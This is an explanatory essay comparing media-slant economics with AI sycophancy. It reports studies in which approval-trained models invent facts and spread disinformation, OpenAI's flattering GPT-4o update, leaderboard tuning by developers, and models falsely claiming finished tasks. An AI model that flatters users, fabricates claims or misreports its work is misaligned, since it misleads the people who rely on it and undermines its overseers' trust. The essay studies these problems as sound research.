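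Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the effect of competition on local television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election. They measured how unequally 74 stations in 58 markets divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Each additional local news broadcaster in a market was associated with a more equal division, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the result held after they controlled for region, population and income. The support is modest, since markets with many stations may differ in other ways and equal time is only a rough sign of accuracy.

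The two models led to opposite advice about the television network Al Jazeera, which US officials in the early 2000s accused of anti-American bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro recommended encouraging more news sources in local languages, which they expected to reduce Al Jazeera's bias. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that new competitors might push the network toward more extreme positions.

### Readers or owners?

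Both models predict that newspapers will lean towards their readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested this on US daily newspapers, starting with politicians' language. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on dead people's assets the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases that separated the parties well and estimated how the use of each varied with the politics of a speaker's constituency. They then counted the phrases in 433 newspapers and calculated what kind of constituency a politician who talked like each newspaper would represent. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", compared with 1.3 times for the more conservative *Washington Times*.

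Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Differences in readers' politics explained about 22 percent of the variation in slant within states, while differences between owners explained about 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because newspapers could also influence local politics, the researchers repeated the analysis using church attendance, which a local paper is unlikely to affect much, to predict how an area would vote. The result was similar. They also estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation from its most profitable slant, though the margin of error was wide.

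The 22 percent figure probably understates readers' influence, because the researchers estimated that about 63 percent of the variation in their measure was noise. A more serious limitation is that they compared newspapers with one another, not with the facts. A newspaper that writes "death tax" may still describe the tax accurately. The study is therefore good evidence that newspapers adopt their readers' political language, but weaker evidence that newspapers misrepresent events to please readers. It also doesn't resolve the dispute about competition, because few of the newspapers had a rival in the same city.

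Owners may matter more on particular subjects, as in the study of unemployment coverage by Larcinese and colleagues. Gentzkow and Shapiro themselves mention research showing that newspapers covered a 1996 telecommunications law more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it.

Local television presents a stronger challenge to the idea that news is slanted toward its audience. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) studied stations bought by the three largest US television conglomerates. Coverage of local events and local politics changed a great deal, in different directions under different owners, yet viewers hardly responded. Many people may watch local news for the weather or the crime reports and put up with the rest. If so, an owner can change the political content without losing many viewers.

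### Do readers knowingly choose slant?

Conservatives would buy conservative papers whether they enjoy having their views confirmed or mistake confirmation for accuracy, so newspapers' behaviour cannot show which explanation is true of readers. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, separated the two explanations in experiments with more than 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

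In one experiment, participants learned that the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office expected a Democratic plan for a $15 minimum wage to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. The researchers told each participant about one of the articles and then offered a newsletter of the *Herald*'s economic coverage. A second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan and an article that left out the figure favourable to Republicans.

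Readers mainly avoided an outlet when its omissions hurt their own side. If they had cared only about accuracy, they would have avoided it whichever side's facts it left out. Among Biden voters, sign-ups fell by 8.6 percentage points, from about 18 percent, when the *Herald* had omitted the fall in poverty, but by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points when it had omitted the figure favourable to Republicans. Among Trump voters, sign-ups fell by 5.2 points after an omission that hurt their side and hardly changed after one that helped it.

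Both groups rated the newsletter as less accurate when the *Herald* had left out a figure, even when the omission favoured their own side. No omission significantly raised demand. Chopra and colleagues estimated that accuracy and confirmation mattered about equally to readers.

This is strong evidence that some readers like having their beliefs confirmed, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed, but weaker evidence against the reputation model, because participants saw exactly what the *Herald* had left out. Ordinary readers seldom know what a newspaper has left out, and the reputation model depends on their uncertainty.

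### What the models predict for assistants

Suppose a café owner believes her business plan is strong, and an AI assistant trained on user approval plays down the rent. The confirmation model implies that she prefers the gentler answer and might still prefer it if she knew about the omission. The reputation model implies that frank criticism makes the assistant look incompetent to her, but that she would want the full facts if she could recognise them. Researchers could test these predictions by showing users what an assistant left out and asking whether they would still choose its answer.

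The slanted answer could do harm in either case, even if every sentence in it were true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental results in which information selected to fit people's hypotheses made them more confident but no closer to the truth.

The reputation model predicts less sycophancy where users soon find out whether an answer was right. An assistant would gain little by praising code that crashes a minute later, but it could gain more by praising the plan for a café that might take a year to fail. Users also have to find out before they rate the answer, or the discovery can't affect the rating. The confirmation model doesn't predict less sycophancy just because users will find out later, though they may care more about accuracy when a mistake would cost them money. The best questions for telling the models apart would therefore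 be ones that users can check quickly and that have little at stake, such as sports predictions.

The models also make different predictions about competition between AI companies. If most users want agreement, the confirmation model predicts that rival companies will supply it at lower prices. If users disagree with one another and companies compete on price, it predicts assistants that cater to opposing camps, unless one assistant can tailor its answers to each user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports little evidence so far that market forces or users' choices are pushing towards greater polarisation, but cautions that the results might differ for subjects closer to people's identities. In the reputation model, a second opinion from another company's assistant makes flattery riskier, while one from the same company may repeat the first.

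Asking raters to compare two answers might also encourage honesty. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a person choosing between an informed chatbot and one that is guessing. Each is rewarded only if she picks it, and she knows enough to rule out some wrong answers. If she chooses at random when both answers seem plausible, a guess is most likely to be picked when it is close to what she already expected. If she instead favours the more extreme of two plausible answers, the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. This is the best outcome the model allows, but real raters may not follow such an odd rule. In some versions of the model, the uninformed chatbot still shifts towards safer and more sycophantic answers.

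Both models predict agreement with whatever the user believes, rather than praise as such, so a café owner who wrongly thinks her plan is weak should be told that it is weak. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that assistants commented less positively on a text when the user claimed to dislike it. If an assistant praises a plan that the user doubts, developers need another explanation, such as people's liking for good news about themselves.

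## What ratings, clicks and thumbs-up measure

In both economic models, a newspaper's owner needs to watch only sales. Broadcasters and AI companies watch several kinds of audience response, and the same product can do well on one and badly on another. The response a company selects for partly determines whether it ends up with flattery, outrage or something useful.

Attention is the time or activity that people give to something, such as minutes of viewing, clicks or messages sent. Approval is the liking they express for it, by giving a thumbs-up or choosing one of two answers. Retention is whether they come back. Considered endorsement is their opinion after they have reflected or seen the results. Companies often group attention and retention together as "engagement".

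| Measure | Who produces it | How soon it arrives | What it concerns | What can raise it without improving the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Everyone who watches, reads or types, mostly without meaning to | Seconds or minutes | One item or one session | Cliffhangers, alarming headlines, answers that leave out a step |
| Approval | Paid raters and the few users who press a button | Usually straight after the item | One item, or a choice between two | Praise, a confident tone, attractive formatting |
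| Retention | Every user, including those who leave | Days to months | A whole schedule or service | Habit, a saved history that is hard to move, a lack of rivals |
| Considered endorsement | People who answer a survey or report back later | Minutes to years | Either an item or a service | Luck, loyalty, a wish to seem respectable |

### Where the measures disagree

Some people watch a talent show every week in order to despise it. Their attention and retention are high, though their approval and endorsement are low. A ratings panel counts them the same way it counts fans. If Smythe was right that broadcasters sell audiences to advertisers, the advertisers have little reason to mind, because they got the viewers they paid for. Chatbot use can be misleading in roughly the same way, as when a user sends forty messages because the chatbot keeps getting the same spreadsheet formula wrong.

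A man with a cold might ask an assistant which antibiotic to take and give a thumbs-down when it correctly tells him that antibiotics don't work against colds. He may have disliked the facts, the tone or the length, and the developer can't tell which from the rating. Waiting for the outcome may not help either. If he gets antibiotics from a relative and feels better within a week, as he would have anyway, he may decide that the assistant was wrong. Approval on reflection is a better guide than an immediate rating only if people can tell what caused the outcome.

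A short answer can score badly because it solved the user's problem quickly. A woman who has just deleted a column of figures asks how to get it back, learns which two keys to press and closes the window after eleven seconds without rating the answer. Someone who gives up after a useless answer leaves much the same record. Their records may diverge over the next month, because she returns with her next problem and the other person doesn't. But her return reflects everything the assistant did for her that month, so a developer can't easily credit it to one answer.

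Slower measures are hard to train on because training needs a score for each of a great many answers. Attention and approval can supply those scores within minutes, before most people know whether an answer was right.

### Twitter's algorithm and what its users wanted

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, so researchers can compare the posts that get attention with those people say they want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of behaviour for each post, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

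Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. At the same time, the team collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They could take part up to four times, and the team collected 1,730 usable surveys.

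The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much participants' averages varied for the unranked tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47), partisanship (0.24) and hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17). The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

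Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the unranked ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Yet Twitter's randomised tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one also became more engaged (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

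The audit is good evidence of a gap between attention and endorsement in politics. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so it doesn't show that attention is useless as a guide. But the algorithm was compared with a list compiled without predicting which tweets a person would like, and a lead of 0.06 is small for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They gave their opinions in a survey about some twenty tweets in a row, which takes more reflection than clicking but doesn't capture what people think once they know the outcome.

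Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by endorsement, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. People who think about what they want may therefore still choose slant. Chopra and colleagues similarly found that readers turned away from a newspaper mainly when its omissions hurt their own party. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced the attacks without giving people more tweets from their own side.

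Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven platforms agreed that many companies predict users' survey answers and include the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can improve retention. A company that wants people to come back may therefore have a commercial reason to accept some loss of attention, though rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

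In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report a similar gap on X. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's values with the posts in two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with.

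This is nearly the reverse of sycophancy. A ranking system that selects for attention can fill a feed with things its user objects to, partly because public quarrels attract onlookers, which a private conversation doesn't have. Social media feeds are therefore a precedent for measures that depart from what people want, but a weaker one for measures that lead to agreement. Votes and thumbs-up are more likely to lead to agreement, since few people use them to approve a post that annoyed them.

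### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on an audience's approval and examined how this affected the models' honesty. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to testing the argument from commercial media in an experiment. They use the title to mean competitive success that a model achieves at the expense of honesty or safety. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

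Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, then played twenty different people, each of whom commented on both versions and chose one.

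El and Zou tried two ways of training a model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested each trained model against its original on 1,024 new sources per task, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misconduct.

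Their summary reports that sales rose 6.3 percent while deceptive marketing rose 14.0 percent, votes rose 4.9 percent while disinformation rose 22.3 percent, and social media engagement rose 7.5 percent while disinformation rose 188.6 percent. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split between the trained model and the original. The increases in misconduct are relative to low starting rates.

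| Task | Trained model's share of choices | Misconduct before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 56.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 2.28% to 2.60% (Llama, text feedback) |
| Elections | 54.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 5.70% to 6.97% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) |
| Social media | 57.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% (Qwen, text feedback) |

Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. Matching the sales and election figures in the same way changes the results slightly. In sales, Llama with text feedback won 55.9 percent of choices, and misrepresentation rose by about three pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its percentages correspond to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards, a difference that could easily come from inconsistency in its checks. In elections, the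 matched result is slightly stronger than the published pairing. Llama with text feedback won 54.9 percent of choices, and its disinformation rate rose from 5.08 to 6.41 percent.

Qwen's social media result is much firmer. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, and the three checks agreed closely. Llama also became more popular with the audience when trained with text feedback, but its rate of flagged posts on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, so invention evidently helped only Qwen.

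"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This caught a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, when the article had reported at least 78. The check would also flag a correct figure that the model had added from another source, and it would miss a false statement with no number in it. The election task had a separate check for populist language, which appeared in 26.7 percent of Qwen's statements before rejection fine-tuning and 30.0 percent after.

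The experiment's main weakness is its audience, which included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with plainer characters, defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models generally won by larger margins, and populism and misrepresentation in sales rose again. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effects of selecting for approval seem to depend on whose approval it is, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would also predict.

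None of these characters could find out that a message was false. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer would eventually receive the case, and might return it or avoid the seller. GPT-4o-mini made no purchases, so the models learned from immediate approval with no later correction. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to penalise fabrication.

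They did test one result on real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred those from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is very close to the simulated result. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treated the 925 choices as independent, although the same people and products recurred. Participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and nobody tested whether they would have noticed the false claims.

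The experiment supports the step from premise 2 to premise 3, at least for Qwen on social media, because training on approval moved the model away from its sources despite instructions to follow them. It is less closely connected to sycophancy, because the model had no particular person to agree with. Each message had to please a majority of twenty people, and the model's instructions contained no information about any of them, so it was writing for the public, as an advertiser does.

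### Leaderboards as ratings

AI companies also compete for the approval of a real public. On Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, anyone can type a request, read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank sports teams. On Arena's scale, ties aside,

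probability that A beats B = 1 / [1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)].

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them. The method accounts for each opponent's strength, so it can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

Small differences in rank can mean very little. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking report from a Chinese technology site, scored Claude Fable 5 at 1507 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 in early September 2026. The two-point lead was within the margin of error, and by the formula, Fable 5 would win only 50.3 percent of votes between the two. The top ten fell within about 15 points, so the leader would have beaten the tenth model about 52 percent of the time.

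Like a television ratings service, Arena produces one public number that companies compete to raise. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million. Unlike a television rating, which measures attention, an Arena vote measures approval of a single exchange. Voters choose before they have acted on the advice and without knowing which company made each answer, which removes the brand loyalty that helps a newspaper keep its readers.

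In April 2025, Meta provided the best-known case of tuning to these votes. Its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came second on the leaderboard, but users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one they had voted for, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality". Willison reproduced a statement in which the site's organisers called that version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that put the public version in 32nd place.

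A fall of thirty places may reflect only a small drop in score, because scores can cluster tightly. The episode still shows that a developer can tune a model to do better with voters and then release a different one. The known differences between the two versions are in style, and nobody has shown that the experimental version agreed with users more.

Developers can also test many versions and publish the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before Llama 4 came out. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The highest of many scores usually overstates how good the model is, because some of its lead is luck. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

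LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of these two scores overlapped. It estimated that luck would add only about 11 points to the best of 50 models after 3,000 votes, and that this would fade as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test several versions, and that doing so helped companies find their best models.

The organisers are probably right about luck, but their answer doesn't deal with versions that voters really do like more than others. If voters prefer a version for its warmth or its emojis, fresh votes will confirm that preference. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model. Both versions were strong candidates by the company's internal measures, and they scored 1059 and 1097. The margins of error were again wide, but a company choosing between such candidates might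 well let the votes decide.

The site also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all its data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of contest with little general improvement.

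Arena has since begun to rank models on conduct as well as popularity. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a ranking Arena introduced in October 2026 covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Claude Fable came ninth in the preliminary results, a month after Claude Fable 5 had led the general ranking. The two rankings may not refer to the same version of the model. Some difference is still likely, because a voter who believes a model's false claim to have finished a task has good reason to vote for that model.

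## How training on approval produces agreement

A vote on Arena records which of two answers one person prefers. In RLHF, many such choices shape the answers a model will write, and raters' slight preference for agreeable answers can become a strong one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the conditions under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

### How a slight preference grows

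In one of their test questions, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that he thinks it can but isn't really sure. Before preference training, a model will sometimes agree with him and sometimes tell him that muscle can't turn into fat.

RLHF penalises drift from the base model, which here means the version that entered this stage of training. If the training works perfectly, every answer ends up with

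new probability = base probability × exp(βr) / Z.

Here r is the answer's reward, exp(βr) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power βr, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, so if β is zero, nothing changes. Zhang and colleagues used the same letter for the inverse quantity, the strength of the penalty.

In this formula, training only changes how common existing answers are. It increases agreement exactly when exp(βr) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, that is, when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

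Developers often use the Bradley–Terry method to fit reward models to raters' choices, and Arena uses the same method for its scores. If the fit is exact, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, its odds are 1.5 and its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

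Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60:40. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another. The odds of agreement start at 30:70, or about 0.43, and training multiplies them by 1.5 to the power β. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 39 percent. With β at 5, it rises to about 76 percent, well above the 60 percent of raters who preferred it.

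If the raters had preferred the correction 60:40, the same training would have cut agreement to about 22 percent at β = 1 and 5 percent at β = 5. Pushing harder towards high rewards therefore increases whichever response already earns the higher reward, whether that is flattery or correction.

The size of the change also depends on how uncertain the base model is. Let p be the share of its answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

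change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same verdict. If the model agreed with the false claim only 1 percent of the time, the 60:40 raters and a β of 5 would raise that to 7 percent. The mechanism should therefore do less damage on questions that a good model gets right whatever the user thinks, such as the capital of Australia, than on questions of judgment, such as the merits of a café plan.

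Answers within each group also differ in quality, and this can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Most corrections have a reward of 0, but one in twenty is unusually clear and tactful and has a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have a higher average reward, and gentle training (β = 1) raises agreement from 30 to 37 percent. Stronger training (β = 2) makes the few excellent corrections so much more likely that agreement falls to 13 percent. Similarly, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards could cause training to increase agreement even when corrections have a higher average reward. A developer who measures sycophancy after light training can't safely assume that further training will keep moving it in the same direction.

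### Tests on reward models

The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and it does not establish how often rewards favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took questions from public collections of trivia and common misconceptions. They added a user's mistaken guess to some questions, and in others they had the user challenge the assistant's earlier answer with a line such as "Are you sure?"

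Researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to correct it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

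On most prompts, the reward models favoured correction. This suggests that preference training does not teach a model to agree with everything, but training would still reinforce a large minority of mistakes.

The team also checked whether the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They had a separate model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to be sycophantic where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less likely where corrections did. The same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners, so this confirms the mathematics more than it shows anything about people.

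Across the whole set of prompts, the model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The number of prompts where agreement scored higher wouldn't predict this by itself. The gaps in reward may have been larger on those prompts, or the reward used in training may have favored agreement more than the three the team tested.

The measured gaps may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user could make an answer warmer or more confident as well as more agreeable, and the team didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy, such as one where the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue.

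Reward models can add their own errors to those of the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines five features of answers, including length, jargon and sycophancy, and reports a poor match between how strongly preference models favour them and how strongly people do. An assistant could therefore become more agreeable than its raters would like.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented commercial case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

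OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

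This fits the theory well, because the gaps in separate rewards add up. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 higher for corrections and the thumbs reward is 0.5 higher for agreement. If the primary reward makes up 80 percent of the total, corrections lead by 0.14, and training at β = 5 cuts agreement from 30 percent to about 18 percent. If the two rewards count equally, agreement leads by 0.10, and the same training raises it to about 41 percent. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights, but they show how giving users' ratings more weight could increase agreement without users becoming any fonder of flattery.

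OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

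*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

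OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update, and the one known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and employees opened a discussion channel about the problem. OpenAISHY chose HH anyway because of the usage figures.

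Approval and retention therefore supported one decision, while a few people who had thought about how the assistant ought to behave supported the opposite one. A television executive would find this disagreement familiar. Retention is supposed to correct for the shallowness of immediate ratings, but it didn't here, at least over the short period of a test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

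The earlier version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a March update called GG, which was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. When an update combines flattery with real improvements, a company can find it hard to remove the flattery without losing the improvements.

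The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own review is more cautious and also mentions memory, which the company had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the reward contributed. The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can get favourable user data, but weaker evidence that user ratings made the model sycophantic.

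*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already warned about training on users' reactions. It pointed out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but few companies disclose enough about their training for a fair comparison.

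OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Usage remained a goal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff in October 2025 about a memo setting a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

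### What raters choose

If people simply reward flattery, records of their choices should show it, most clearly where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this pattern in three public collections of such records, and their results are the strongest evidence that people don't simply reward flattery.

HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' choices, and Chatbot Arena contains visitors' votes. Community Alignment, which was designed to capture a variety of values, contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries. The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

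| Collection | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap, in percentage points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Preferred answers were only slightly more validating, and ties were the most common result in every collection. Much of the preference for validation was also justified. Where users made valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The gaps are much smaller in the last column, which counts only agreement that the grader considered inappropriate.

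Raters differed most over moral and personal claims. In one of the study's examples, a landlord ignored black mould until his tenant's daughter became ill, and the tenant now plans to ruin his ratings using several fake accounts. She deserves sympathy, but not support for the fake accounts. When users' moral claims were invalid, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred responses that challenged the user.

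As the stakes rose from low to high, the general preference for validation increased from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The collections contain different people, tasks and conversations, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the results. Some raters may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect this is most likely when people rate answers to their own prompts.

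These figures depend on an AI grader. It matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 92 percent of a test set of 299 answers, but the annotators also co-wrote the study. Two other AI graders agreed with it only moderately about which answers were inappropriate. All three graders found the same direction in every collection, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

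Sharma and colleagues had earlier analysed HH-RLHF and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The newer study is consistent with this and adds that many of those beliefs were correct.

### Why a weak preference can still matter

The gaps in inappropriate agreement are small partly because many pairs are ties. In 84.8 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so a reward model can't learn from those pairs whether to favor such agreement. In the other 15.2 percent, only one answer agreed inappropriately. That answer won in 8.8 percent of all pairs and lost in 6.4 percent, a split of about 58:42, which is close to the 60:40 in the worked example.

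The same calculation gives about 55:45 for Chatbot Arena and almost exactly 50:50 for Community Alignment. In the worked example, the base model agrees 30 percent of the time and β is 5. With these odds, agreement rises to about 68 percent with HH-RLHF's raters, 56 percent with Chatbot Arena's and 32 percent with Community Alignment's, so a two-point gap in a table can correspond to a large change in how often a model agrees.

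The calculation is only a rough illustration because it pools very different prompts, assumes the grader's labels are correct, and leaves out every other reward. But it suggests that the size of the preference is a poor predictor of the size of the effect, and that the choice of raters may matter a great deal.

A preference for agreeing with users who are right could also spread to cases where they are wrong. Raters rightly disliked answers that contradicted correct users. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer pushed back inappropriately in 6.3 percent of comparisons, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2 percent. But a reward model has to infer a general rule from thousands of such choices, and "agreement scores well" is easier to learn than "agreement scores well when the user is right". Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train models on the collections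 to test it.

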